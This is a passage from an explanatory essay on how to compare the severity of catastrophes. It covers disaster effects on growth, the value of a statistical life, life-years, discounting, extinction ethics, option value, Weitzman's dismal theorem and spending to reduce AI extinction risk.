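Cavallo and colleagues grouped disasters by the share of the population killed. For the four deadliest, each with more than 233 deaths per million people, income per person ten years later was on average 10% lower than at the time of the disaster. They estimated that without the disaster it would have risen by about 18%, so these countries ended up about 24% below their estimated path. But revolutions followed two of the four disasters, in Iran and Nicaragua, and once the researchers allowed for this, the effect was no longer significant. They also found no significant effect with lower cut-offs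 of about 17 deaths per million (18 disasters) or 7 per million (22 disasters).

Hsiang and Jina (2014), in *The Causal Effect of Environmental Catastrophe on Long-Run Economic Growth*, reached a much gloomier conclusion about tropical cyclones. They used weather data to reconstruct the winds that 6,700 cyclones brought to each country between 1950 and 2008. Then they compared each country's growth after stormier years with its growth at other times, allowing for its long-term trend and for anything that affected the whole world in a given year. A cyclone's path is largely random, so a country's stormy and calm years should otherwise be alike.

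In their results, a cyclone stronger than 90% of those in the data leaves income per person 7.4% lower twenty years later than it would otherwise have been, with no rebound. The loss builds up at about half a percentage point of growth a year for fifteen years. Hardly anyone would notice it, since an average country's GDP grows by about 50% over twenty years.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Cavallo and colleagues had so few disasters to study that they could easily have missed a loss of a few percent, and they stopped after ten years, before most of the damage that Hsiang and Jina describe would have built up fully. They also picked disasters by death toll, which depends on a country's poverty and building quality as well as the disaster's force. Hsiang and Jina used wind speed, which avoids that problem, so their evidence looks stronger for cyclones. But the yearly effect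 they find is so small that a slight error in a country's estimated trend, repeated for fifteen years, could produce a large false loss. And a cyberattack that leaves buildings standing may have quite different effects from a cyclone.

Whether output recovers can matter more than the size of the initial loss. Suppose the Cyber case's $60 billion is all lost output. If output is back on its path a year later, the loss stays at $60 billion. If output remains $60 billion below its path every year, the five-year loss is $300 billion. If it never recovers, the same calculation we used for the ferry's future earnings, with an interest rate of 5%, gives a loss of $60 billion ÷ 0.05 = $1.2 trillion, which is close to the Economic case's $1.5 trillion.

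### When AI also raises output

AI makes the choice of path harder because it can raise output and cause losses at the same time. Suppose a $30 trillion economy would grow by 2% in a year without AI and by 4% with it, but attackers who use AI then destroy 0.5% of that year's output, leaving it at $31.04 trillion. Without AI, output would have reached $30.6 trillion, so a comparison with that path shows a gain of about $440 billion and no loss. With AI but without the attacks, it would have reached $31.2 trillion, so the attacks cost about $160 billion. Someone deciding how much to spend on defence needs this second figure.

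Gains to some people can hide losses to others in the same way. The Bureau of Economic Analysis reports that US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Gross domestic income, the total that people and companies earn from producing this output, grew at 4.4%. But pay and benefits made up only 49.6% of that income, according to International Business Times, and 2026 is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which their share is below half.

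Workers' share of income can shrink without their pay falling if profits grow faster than pay, but that doesn't mean workers have gained from AI. In the invented example below, AI speeds up growth and reduces workers' share of income.

| | This year | Next year without AI | Next year with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | $30 trillion | $30.6 trillion | $31.2 trillion |
| Share going to pay and benefits | 50% | 50% | 48.5% |
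| Pay and benefits | $15 trillion | $15.3 trillion | $15.13 trillion |
| Profits and other income | $15 trillion | $15.3 trillion | $16.07 trillion |

Pay rises by about $130 billion over the year, but it is about $170 billion lower than it would have been without AI. Other income is about $770 billion higher than it would have been without AI. An analyst who looks only at total income finds a gain of $600 billion and no harm.

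The US figures don't show whether anything like this is happening. The Bureau of Economic Analysis attributes the growth to investment, consumer spending and government spending, and does not say how much of it is due to AI. Some of the investment is probably data centre construction, which adds to GDP whether or not AI later makes anyone more productive.

The figures also don't show why the workers' share is falling. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026) uses a different measure, which covers businesses outside farming. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reports that this share was 63.9% in early 2000 and 53.7% in early 2026. The decline began long before today's AI models, and economists have blamed it on foreign competition, weaker unions and the growing power of large companies, among other things. The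 share fell 0.9 points between the first and second quarters of 2026, much faster than the average of about 0.1 points a quarter since 2000. That might be an early sign of AI's effect, but the share varies a lot from quarter to quarter.

To find out, researchers would have to estimate the middle column of the table, and the methods that work for disasters are hard to apply to AI. Cavallo and colleagues could compare a country hit by a disaster with countries that had not been, but AI has reached every large economy within a few years. Hsiang and Jina could rely on the random movements of storms, but companies choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do may already have been growing faster. Comparing industries that adopted AI early with those that adopted it late would help, but would miss a fall in pay that affected all of them equally.

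## Putting deaths and money on one scale

Measured by lost output, the death of a retired person costs almost nothing. To give deaths more weight and still compare them with money, economists use the *value of a statistical life* (VSL), the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death.

### From a small risk to a value per death

EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency, explains the idea with a group of 100,000 people. Suppose that, on average, each of them would pay $100 to lower their risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. The group would pay $10 million in total and could expect one fewer death, so the VSL is $10 million:

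VSL = payment per person ÷ reduction in each person's risk = $100 ÷ 0.00001 = $10 million

Nobody in this group has put a price on their own life or anyone else's. EPA worried that the term "value of a statistical life" suggests they have, and proposed "value of mortality risk reduction" instead. Most economists still use the older term.

Most of the evidence on how people trade money against the risk of death comes from wages. Suppose two roofing jobs are alike, except that one carries an extra 1 in 20,000 risk of death each year and pays $700 more a year. Workers who choose the riskier job accept $700 × 20,000 = $14 million per expected death. Other researchers look at what people pay for safer cars or smoke detectors, or ask people what they would pay to reduce a risk.

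Real jobs differ in many ways besides risk, and workers may misjudge the danger, so the estimates vary a lot. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2019) cites a study of airbags and used-car prices that found a VSL of $9 million to $11 million, and another of soldiers' re-enlistment bonuses that found $3 million to $4 million.

### The values US agencies use

For 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses a central value of $14.1 million per statistical life, with a low of $6.6 million and a high of $21.5 million (Kearsley, 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*). The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Both departments raise their values as prices and real incomes rise. EPA's guide recommends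 $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which analysts update to the year they are studying.

Two agencies changed their practice in early 2026. The Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew 2024 guidance that, in some calculations, valued the death of anyone under 18 at twice an adult's, and went back to one value for all ages. The Commission objected that the evidence came from only four survey-based studies, and that the value assigned to a person's death would halve on their 18th birthday (Federal Register, 2026). EPA (2026) went further and stopped putting any dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, two common air pollutants.

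The table below applies the HHS values to three of the invented cases. Each total is the case's recorded cost plus the number of deaths times the VSL.

| Value per death | Cyber (20 deaths) | Bio (40,000 deaths) | Economic (none recorded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $60 billion | $20 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| $6.6 million | $60.1 billion | $284 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| $14.1 million | $60.3 billion | $584 billion | $1.5 trillion |
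| $21.5 million | $60.4 billion | $880 billion | $1.5 trillion |

Bio is worse than Cyber if a death counts for more than about $1 million, and worse than Economic only if a death counts for more than $37 million. The HHS range is wide, but all of it lies between those two figures, so every value in it ranks Bio above Cyber and below Economic.

The Bio total could still be slightly too high. A person's VSL already reflects the income they expect to live on, so if the $20 billion includes the future earnings of people who died, adding it to the VSL figure counts some of the loss twice.

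### When a catastrophe kills a large share of the population

Multiplying deaths by the VSL works less well for very large disasters. The 1918–19 influenza pandemic killed 4 to 5% of the people in Europe and the United States, but according to Martin and Pindyck (*The Economic Journal*, 2021), it hardly affected GDP or survivors' consumption. They built a model to estimate how large a cut in everyone's consumption would be as bad as losing that many people, which can't be worked out from GDP figures.

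The answer depends on three quantities:

- φ (phi) is the fraction of the population that dies.
- *s* is the VSL divided by a person's lifetime wealth, or equivalently by their lifetime consumption. Americans consumed about $41,000 each in 2017, or roughly $1.6 million over a lifetime, so a VSL of $11.2 million means *s* = 7. Most estimates of *s* fall between 3 and 10.
- η (eta) is risk aversion, the same quantity that set the weights for well-being losses. Martin and Pindyck assume that it is greater than 1.

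The model starts with everyone's consumption at 1 and measures welfare with the utility function u(c) = c^(1 − η)/(1 − η). At that starting point, a small change in consumption changes utility by the same amount. A death that counts for *s* times lifetime consumption therefore costs *s* units of utility, and the deaths of a fraction φ of the population cost *s*φ. If everyone's consumption instead falls permanently by a fraction *x*, the loss is

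[(1 − x)^(1 − η) − 1]/(η − 1)

Setting this equal to *s*φ and solving for *x* gives

x = 1 − [sφ(η − 1) + 1]^(1/(1 − η))

Suppose a pandemic kills 5% of people, and *s* = 7. If η = 2, the expression in square brackets is 7 × 0.05 × 1 + 1 = 1.35, and *x* = 1 − 1/1.35, or about 26%. If η = 4, it is 7 × 0.05 × 3 + 1 = 2.05, and *x* is 1 minus the inverse of its cube root, or about 21%. So the pandemic would be as bad as everybody permanently losing a fifth to a quarter of their consumption.

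Simple multiplication would give 7 × 5% = 35%. The model gives a lower figure because each additional cut hurts more as people get poorer, so a smaller total cut is enough to match the deaths. This effect is stronger when η is higher and disappears when death tolls are small. In the Bio case, about 0.012% of the population dies, and both methods give an equivalent cut of 0.08%.

### Willingness to pay to avoid pandemics

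The calculation so far concerns severity, since it assumes the pandemic has happened. Martin and Pindyck also estimate society's *willingness to pay*, the largest share of consumption it would give up, now and in every future year, to remove a threat. That share depends on both how likely and how severe the threat is.

In Martin and Pindyck's lower-risk scenario, a pandemic arrives every 50 years on average and kills about 4% of the population. With *s* = 7 and η = 3, willingness to pay to remove the threat is around 10% of consumption. It rises to 18% in their higher-risk scenario, where pandemics are twice as frequent and economic slumps do more damage in total. A tenth of US consumption was more than $1 trillion in 2018, when the budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was about $8 billion. But willingness to pay is a maximum, and Martin and Pindyck cite studies suggesting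 that governments could greatly reduce the risk for far less.

About a third of the willingness to pay to avoid pandemics comes from the threat of economic slumps. People who might be poorer in future have more to fear from any further loss. Removing one threat can therefore be worth more when others exist, which is one reason the values of removing several threats can't simply be added together.

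Martin and Pindyck (2017), in *Death and Destruction in the Economics of Catastrophes*, give an exact rule for two independent threats to consumption. If w₁ and w₂ are the values of removing each threat while the other remains, the value of removing both, w₁₂, satisfies

(1 − w₁₂)^(1 − η) = (1 − w₁)^(1 − η) + (1 − w₂)^(1 − η) − 1

Suppose η = 2 and removing either threat alone is worth 20% of consumption. The right-hand side is 1/0.8 + 1/0.8 − 1 = 1.5, so society keeps 1/1.5, or two-thirds, of its consumption. Removing both threats is therefore worth 33.3% of consumption, less than the 40% you get by adding the two separate values.

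The missing 6.7 points have two sources. People expect to be better off once the first threat is gone, so removing the second is worth only 16.7% of consumption to them instead of 20%. If they have already given up 20%, that 16.7% also comes out of the remaining 80%, which makes it 13.3% of the original total.

This can change what a government should do. If removing each threat costs 18% of consumption, both projects look worthwhile on their own, because each is worth 20%. But after the government removes one threat, removing the other is worth only 16.7%, which is less than it costs, so the government should remove only one.

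Martin and Pindyck made rough estimates for seven threats, including a deadly virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism and floods. With η = 2, the values of removing each threat separately sum to 46.3% of consumption, but removing all seven together is worth 33.9%. When one threat kills people and the other reduces consumption, the exact rule no longer applies, but the combined value is still less than the sum. Anyone who adds separate willingness-to-pay figures for large cyber, biological and economic risks will also overstate the total.

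### Where the conversion breaks down

Researchers estimate the VSL from small risks. EPA's rules, for instance, typically lower a person's risk of death by at most 1 in 1,000 a year. Someone who would pay $1,410 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk has a VSL of $14.1 million, but they probably wouldn't accept $14.1 million in exchange for certain death. They probably couldn't pay that much to avoid it either, because with *s* = 7, the VSL is seven times everything a person will consume in their life. Using the VSL to value large risks therefore understates the compensation people would require and overstates what they could pay to avoid those risks.

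The second problem appears when analysts apply the VSL to a whole country. Martin and Pindyck calculate that the lives of all Americans would total about $3,000 trillion, almost four times the present value of 40 years of US GDP. At the current HHS value, 340 million lives total $4,800 trillion, or about 145 times annual US output of $33 trillion. No society could pay that much, and Martin and Pindyck accept that adding up individual VSLs overstates what a society would pay.

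Their formula avoids impossible payments, because it never gives a cut in consumption of more than 100%. But when φ is large, it gives deaths too little weight. With *s* = 7 and η = 4, it equates the deaths of 80% of the population with a 62% cut in everyone's consumption. Few people would rather face an 80% chance of dying than live on 38% of their income, at least in a rich country. The formula equates the death of everyone with a 64% cut, and it doesn't count the people who would have been born later.

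The results also depend heavily on *s*. In their 2017 work, Martin and Pindyck compared a virus that kills about 5% of people once every 50 years with nuclear terrorism that cuts consumption by about 5.5% once every 25 years. They left out the deaths from the bomb. With η = 4, their estimates of willingness to pay were:

| VSL as a multiple of lifetime consumption | Virus | Nuclear terrorism |
|---|---|---|
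| 7 | 10.2% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 4.9% | 5.6% |

Both values of *s* are within the published range, but the ranking of the two threats depends on which value is used. If preventing each threat costs 5% of consumption, the best choice in the model is to prevent both when *s* = 7 and only nuclear terrorism when *s* = 3.

Another difficulty is that the VSL rises with income, because richer people can pay more for safety. HHS assumes that it rises in proportion to income, so people with a tenth of the average American income would have a VSL of $1.4 million. Martin and Pindyck cite research in which a 1% rise in income raises the VSL by only 0.5 to 0.6%. At 0.5%, the same people would have a VSL of about $4.5 million. An outbreak that killed 40,000 people in a country that poor would count as a loss of $56 billion on the first assumption and about $180 billion on the second. The same number of deaths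 in the United States would count as $564 billion.

This fairly describes what people can afford but is a poor measure of how bad their deaths are. Weighting by income, as in estimates of well-being losses, would turn their $1.4 million back into $14 million if η = 1. An analyst who lowers the VSL for poor countries and then adds up unweighted dollars makes only half the correction. The simplest remedy is to use one value for everyone. EPA already recommends this within the United States, regardless of age or income, and it makes even more sense for comparing harms that could occur anywhere.

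### Counting years instead of deaths

With a single VSL, the death of a 90-year-old counts as just as bad as the death of a child. Some analysts prefer to count *life-years*, the years that the victims would otherwise have lived. To convert these into money, HHS takes the 40.7 more years that a 40-year-old can expect to live, discounts them so that later years count for less, and divides the VSL by the total.

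At a discount rate of 3%, the 40.7 years shrink to 23.1, so a life-year is worth $14.1 million ÷ 23.1 ≈ $611,000. At 7%, they shrink to 13.7, and a life-year is worth $1.03 million. *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year* (Solum, 2026) reproduces the abstract of a study by W. Kip Viscusi, a leading VSL researcher. Viscusi used death rates by industry and occupation to estimate that a life-year is worth $600,000 to $800,000 at 3% and more than twice as much at 10%.

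Suppose an outbreak kills 1,000 people who each had eight years left, and a factory explosion kills 400 people aged 40.

| | Outbreak | Explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1,000 | 400 |
| Life-years lost | 8,000 | 16,280 |
| Value at $14.1 million per death | $14.1 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Value per life-year, discounted at 3% | $4.3 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Value per life-year, discounted at 7% | $6.1 billion | $5.6 billion |

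The outbreak is worse by deaths, and the explosion is worse by life-years. If each life-year is given a dollar value, the order depends on the discount rate, which an analyst could easily treat as a technical detail. At 7%, the later years of a long life count for so little that losing 40 years is only a little over twice as bad as losing eight.

Whether it is fairer to count life-years than deaths is a moral question. Most people think it is worse for someone to die at 20 than at 90, but they may still object when a government acts on that belief. According to the Federal Register notice, EPA used a lower value for people over 65 in a 2003 analysis, which caused such an outcry that agencies have avoided this "senior discount" ever since.

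Deaths and life-years both leave out people who fall ill and survive. HHS includes them by using *quality-adjusted life-years* (QALYs), in which a year of poor health counts as only part of a year. Suppose the Bio outbreak also left 2 million survivors in worse health for a year, and each lost a tenth of that year's quality. The loss would be 200,000 QALYs, worth $145 billion at the HHS value of $726,000 each, which would make the illness alone more severe than the whole Cyber case.

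The economist Ilan Noy has proposed a *disaster life-years index*, which measures harm in years instead of money. It covers deaths, people who are injured or otherwise affected, and property damage. To convert the damage into years, the index divides it by income per person, which gives the years of human effort needed to replace what the disaster destroyed.

A simplified version, which leaves out the injured and counts each of those years in full, can compare two of the invented cases. At their country's GDP of about $88,000 per person, Cyber's $60 billion equals 680,000 years, and its 20 deaths add fewer than 1,000. Bio's $20 billion equals 227,000 years. Bio is more severe if its 40,000 victims had more than about 11 years left on average. With 40.7 years left, their deaths add 1.63 million years and Bio is much more severe, but with only eight years left, they add 320,000 and Cyber is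 more severe.

An index of this kind is useful for comparing countries because it counts a year of life the same everywhere and gives the same amount of damage more weight in a poor country, where people need longer to make up for it. Analysts who dislike pricing lives may also find it more comfortable to use, but it still contains an exchange rate between lives and money. In the simplified version, a year of life is worth one year's output per person, or $88,000, which is about a seventh of the HHS value.

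### Should anyone price lives at all?

Many people think it is wrong to weigh deaths against money. Suppose a company could earn $1 billion from a product that would kill 50 strangers. At $14.1 million each, the deaths come to $705 million, so the product seems to leave society $295 million better off. Hardly anyone would accept this as a reason to sell it. According to EPA's guide, a policy passes a benefit-cost test if those who gain could in principle compensate those who lose, but nobody can compensate the dead.

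The VSL may also be a poor guide to harms that others impose on people, because it shows what people accept when they have a choice. The roofer in the earlier example took the riskier job and received the extra $700, but someone who dies because criminals shut down a hospital's computers never agreed to the risk or got anything for it.

The usual reply is that every budget implies a price for preventing a death. Suppose a health ministry pays $100 million for a programme that prevents 20 deaths and turns down another that would prevent 10 deaths for $200 million. If both programmes are meant only to prevent deaths, the ministry has acted as if preventing one were worth between $5 million and $20 million. Leaving the price unstated doesn't remove it, and can lead to more deaths. If one department spends $50 million for each death it prevents while another turns down chances to prevent deaths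 at $2 million each, moving $50 million from the first to the second would prevent 25 deaths instead of one.

This reply is convincing about spending, but it doesn't excuse the company with the dangerous product, because causing a death is morally different from failing to prevent one. A government can use a price per life to help divide a safety budget without permitting anyone to kill at that price. Ranking harms by severity is closer to dividing a budget, since the point is usually to decide which harm to guard against first. AI companies and legislatures also imply a price per life whenever they treat a number of deaths and a sum of money as equally bad in their severity thresholds.

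The EPA recently stopped putting a dollar value on the health effects of air pollution. It gave a scientific reason rather than a moral one, saying that its earlier figures gave the public "a false sense of precision", given the uncertainty about how much harm pollution does at low levels. In The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026), the EPA spokeswoman Carolyn Holran said that the agency still considered these effects and that "not monetizing" them did not mean "not valuing" them.

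Critics doubt that this will work in practice. Viscusi told Planet Detroit that valuing expected lives saved at zero was "unprecedented" and would undermine the rationale for all health and safety rules. The research organisation Resources for the Future argues that leaving out health benefits biases the analysis towards weaker regulation. The omitted benefits can be large. The organisation's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that the extra air pollution from repealing vehicle and power-plant standards will add about $780 billion to the benefits that Americans forgo.

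EPA is right that a single dollar figure can hide a lot of uncertainty, but it could have published a range, as HHS does for the VSL. The first analysis under the new policy, for a rule on gas turbines, estimates that operators will save $34 million to $87 million by 2032, at a 3% discount rate. It reports the effect on pollution only in tons, with emissions of nitrogen oxides slightly higher at first and up to 296 tons a year lower by 2032. It doesn't estimate how many deaths the change in pollution would cause or prevent, so readers who reject EPA's old price for a life can't apply their own or weigh the deaths against the money without a price.

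## Irreversible outcomes and their probabilities

"A 1% chance of extinction" combines a probability with an outcome, while "50,000 deaths" is only an outcome. A severity column should therefore list "everyone dies" and "50,000 people die", with the probability of each in a separate column.

A probability also needs a period. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats an irreversible loss of human control over AI as a *hazard*, the chance that it happens in a given month if it hasn't happened already. One proposal that Gan studies, from the AI Futures Project, would cap this kind of risk at, for example, 1% per company per month. A steady monthly hazard h gives a probability over n months of

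P = 1 − e^(−hn)

so a company that stays at the cap for a year creates a risk of about 11%. If three companies did so, and their risks were independent, the total would be about 30%.

### Expected deaths

The simplest way to compare the two entries is to multiply each death toll by its probability. A little over 8 billion people are alive today, so a 1% chance of extinction comes to about 80 million *expected deaths*, equal to the deaths from 2,000 outbreaks like the Bio case. By this measure, even a 1 in 200,000 chance of extinction is as bad as the certain loss of Bio's 40,000 lives.

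Expected deaths, like expected losses in dollars, can be the same for very different situations. A disaster that is certain to kill 80 million people and a 1% chance of human extinction both amount to about 80 million expected deaths. After the disaster, billions of survivors could mourn, rebuild and take precautions. The extinction risk has a 99% chance of killing nobody, but if extinction happened, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. The measure also counts only people alive now, so it leaves out everyone who might have been born later.

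### Parfit's comparison

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. With today's population, the first war would kill about 7.9 billion people and the second would kill 80 million more. Judged by deaths alone, the step from peace to the first war is 99 times as bad as the step from the first war to the second. Parfit thought the second step was much worse, because it would also prevent the rest of human history.

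Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, quotes this passage and turns the idea into a calculation. The argument needs six premises:

1. Lives usually have positive value, and their values add up.
2. The value of a life doesn't depend on when someone lives it.
3. It doesn't depend on whether the person already exists or might be born later.
4. If humanity survives, a vast number of people will live in the future.
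5. Extinction prevents all of those lives, while survivors of a lesser catastrophe can rebuild.
6. The best action is the one with the highest expected value.

Bostrom adopts the first three as simplifying assumptions. For the fourth, he supposes that Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years. If each lives for a century, that makes 10¹⁶ lives, over a million times the number of people alive today. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 100 million lives. The economist Charles Jones notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) that Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) also emphasises the potentially trillions of people whose existence is at stake.

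The fifth premise is a claim about history as well as ethics. On this view, the two wars would be almost equally bad if the survivors of the 99% war were unlikely ever to recover. Bostrom thinks people would probably rebuild even after a complete collapse of civilisation, but nobody has experienced a collapse on that scale.

### People who may never exist

*Person-affecting* views reject the third premise. They hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, and that people who are never born lose nothing. On these views, extinction would still have the largest possible death toll, but it would be only slightly worse than a war that killed 99% of people.

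These views also have trouble with policies that change who is born. Suppose a policy poisons the water 300 years from now and also changes who meets whom, so that different people are born. The people who drink the water would not have existed without the policy. If their lives are still worth living, the policy hasn't made them worse off, yet most people would say it was wrong.

A view can also give each future person partial weight. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, observes that economists who model climate catastrophes implicitly use average welfare. On that principle, a painless disaster that halves the population counts as no loss if the survivors live as well as before. Millner prefers *critical-level utilitarianism*, in which a life adds value only to the extent that its well-being exceeds a set level. If that level is 8 and future people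 live at 10, each counts for 2 instead of 10. This cuts Bostrom's total of 10¹⁶ lives to the equivalent of 2 × 10¹⁵, still far more than the number of people alive today.

People can also care about extinction without adding up lives. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who bases ethics partly on loyalty to the future of humanity as a shared project. His view gives a strong reason to prevent extinction, but it doesn't provide a number to put in a table.

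### What discounting does to the total

Discounting is an objection to the second premise. Economists discount future money partly because they expect people to be richer later, which is no reason to give those people's lives less weight. The dispute is about *pure time preference*, which means giving welfare less weight simply because it comes later. At a rate of 1% a year, one death today counts the same as about 145 deaths 500 years from now, and at 3% it counts the same as about 2.6 million.

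Many philosophers find that hard to defend. Economists also disagree about the discount rate, and *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) runs its model with both the average rate economists recommend and the average philosophers suggest.

A more modest reason for discounting is that humanity might die out anyway. If other dangers carry a steady 0.1% chance of extinction each year, humanity can expect to last about 1,000 more years rather than a billion, and future lives count for less, just as they would under a 0.1% discount rate. Bostrom's total therefore holds only if later risks become extremely small. He thinks they might, because a disaster on one planet couldn't end a civilisation with self-sustaining colonies elsewhere.

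The table shows how much these choices matter. Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives amount to 10 million births a year for a billion years. At a discount rate of r, they count as about 10 million ÷ r lives today, in addition to the 8 billion people already alive.

| Weight on future people | Lives lost in an extinction | Expected loss from a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 billion | 80 million |
| Discounted at 3% a year | 8.3 billion | 83 million |
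| Discounted at 1% a year | 9 billion | 90 million |
| Discounted at 0.1% a year | 18 billion | 180 million |
| Full weight | 10,000 trillion | 100 trillion |

Suppose a government can either stop a pandemic that would certainly kill 100 million people or remove a 1% chance of extinction. Ignoring the pandemic's own effect on later births, the government should stop the pandemic according to the first three rows and remove the extinction risk according to the last two. The expected loss is over a million times larger in the last row than in the first, and nearly all of that difference comes from lowering the discount rate from 0.1% to zero.

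### Very small probabilities

With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, the sixth premise has the strange consequence that a project with a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing extinction is better than one that would certainly save 900,000 people, because the expected number of lives saved is a million. But nobody can tell a chance of 1 in 10 billion from one of 1 in 10 trillion, or be sure that the project wouldn't slightly increase the risk. Bostrom also gives a much larger estimate of 10⁵² future lives, which includes minds that run on computers. If the calculation uses that figure, a guess about such minds can outweigh everything known about people alive today.

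Ignoring small probabilities altogether isn't safe either. If a thousand laboratories each dismiss a one-in-a-million chance of destroying a city, together they accept a risk of about 1 in 1,000. Very low estimates can also be wrong. Suppose engineers calculate a risk of 1 in a billion, but their analysis has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, in which case the risk is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about 1 in a million, a thousand times their figure. Bostrom makes this point about low-probability risks in general.

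Estimates of extinction risk from AI are usually not tiny. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. These estimates are judgements rather than measured frequencies. Still, someone who refuses to act on one-in-a-billion chances can take a 5% chance seriously. The objection to acting on very small probabilities remains strong against claims that a particular grant or rule would reduce the risk by a tiny amount.

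The argument from future lives implies that people today should bear extreme costs to reduce the risk of catastrophe. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments can't ask this of people, but that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on prevention.

### The value of waiting

Economists can give irreversible losses extra weight without counting the welfare of future generations. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) does so for land that developers want to build on. Once they build, nobody can restore the original landscape, but if they wait, they can still build later.

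Suppose a government can turn a forest into farmland worth $60 million in each of two periods. Left alone, the forest is worth $20 million in the first period. In the second, it has a 40% chance of being worth $200 million, perhaps because scientists find a useful drug there, and a 60% chance of being worth $10 million.

| Decision | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Clear it now | 60 + 60 = $120 million |
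| Commit to preserving it in both periods | 20 + 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 10 = $106 million |
| Wait, learn its value, then choose | 20 + 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 60 = $136 million |

An analyst who compares only the first two rows would clear the forest. Waiting is worth $16 million more than clearing it now, because the government can keep the forest if it proves valuable and clear it if it doesn't. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* calls this gain quasi-option value. The gain does not depend on risk aversion. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, stresses that waiting has this value only if the decision maker learns something and is still free to act on it.

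Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to AI. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that may turn out to be disastrous, and some sectors then can't switch back. Society becomes more optimistic as time passes without a disaster. If people initially think there is a 10% chance that a disaster is coming, and it would arrive at a rate of 20% a year, five years without one lower their estimate to about 4%. The best policy in the model is to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up later. If the technology improves faster, it is often best to adopt it more slowly, because the potential damage grows with its capabilities.

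Pausing development deprives an AI company's customers of some benefits and doesn't remove the danger from models already in use. In Gan's scenario, which is based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, developing at full speed carries a 75% chance of losing control. Doing safety research first cuts this to 8%, even if the research is only about as productive as the policy requires, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Gan reports the risk and the lost value separately, without putting a price on losing control. If safety research taught the company nothing, the delay would reduce the risk very little.

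Few studies have measured the size of option value in practice. The OECD describes one on Costa Rican forests, in which option value mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to other countries. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about a polluted lake in Iowa, giving up the chance to learn more accounted for over 75% of what they would pay for cleaner water.

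### The dismal theorem

The forest example used known probabilities. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asked what happens when people must estimate the chance of a disaster far outside their experience. His answer, the *dismal theorem*, depends on how much worse each disaster is than the last and how quickly disasters become less likely as they get worse.

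If risk aversion η is 2, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to people after they lose 90% of their consumption as it was before, and 10,000 times as much after they lose 99%. In the invented example below, the probability of a loss falls very fast as the loss grows in a *thin-tailed* distribution, and much more slowly in a *fat-tailed* one. Each loss's contribution is the value of the extra dollar after that loss times the probability of the loss.

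| Consumption lost | Value of an extra dollar | Thin tail: probability | Contribution | Fat tail: probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.00000001 | 1 in 16,000 | 0.6 |
| 99.9% | 1 million | 1 in 10²⁷ | Almost 0 | 1 in 81,000 | 12 |

An analyst can safely ignore the worst disasters if the distribution of harms has a thin tail, but not if the tail is so fat that each worse level of harm adds more to the expected loss than the one before, because the total then has no limit. Weitzman showed that people who must infer the spread of outcomes from limited data should use a fat-tailed distribution even if the true one is thin-tailed. An extra dollar passed on to the future then has infinite expected value.

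Weitzman kept the amount society should spend finite by setting a floor under consumption, based on something like a VSL for civilisation as a whole. The analysis then depends on the value of civilisation, which nobody knows how to measure. With η at 2, the floor is 1% of today's consumption if losing civilisation is as bad as losing 100 years of consumption, and 0.1% if it is as bad as losing 1,000 years.

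Millner reviews replies by Horowitz and Lange and by Karp, who argue that the infinity is less alarming than it looks because the theorem concerns the first tiny sum set aside for the future. Once people have set aside a substantial amount, another dollar is worth less, so the best total to save is finite. Millner objects that this assumes the savings are certain to survive the disaster. A policy that only changes the odds may not remove the infinity.

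Millner finds another reply more convincing: economists can choose a utility function that keeps the loss finite. But they then have to decide how bad the worst outcome is, which he sees as an ethical question as much as a technical one. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was more committed to the basic ideas than to any particular mathematical form. Even if the loss is finite, an estimate of AI risk based on typical incidents can miss most of the expected loss if very rare ones are bad enough.

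### How much to spend against extinction

Jones avoids most of these disputes by asking what people alive today should pay to protect themselves. At $10 million per statistical life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to an average American, more than a year's GDP per person ($85,000). His baseline assumes that:

- AI carries a one-time 1% risk of extinction, which arrives after ten years.
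- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- Welfare counts for 1% less with each year of delay.
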